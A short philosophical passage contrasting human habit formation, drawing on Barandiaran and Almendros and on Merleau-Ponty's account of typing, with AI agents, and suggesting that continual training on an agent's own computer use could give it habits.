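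Barandiaran and Almendros think that people, unlike bacteria, sustain themselves partly as networks of habits, which their actions keep reshaping. This part of their argument bears most directly on typing, and it is close to Merleau-Ponty's explanation of why a typist doesn't have to think about the keys. Typing "swim" a few hundred times changes a typist, but issuing the same command that many times normally doesn't change a model. Developers could change this by continually training an agent on its own computer use. The agent might then acquire habits with a particular keyboard or screen, even if its goals still came from other people.
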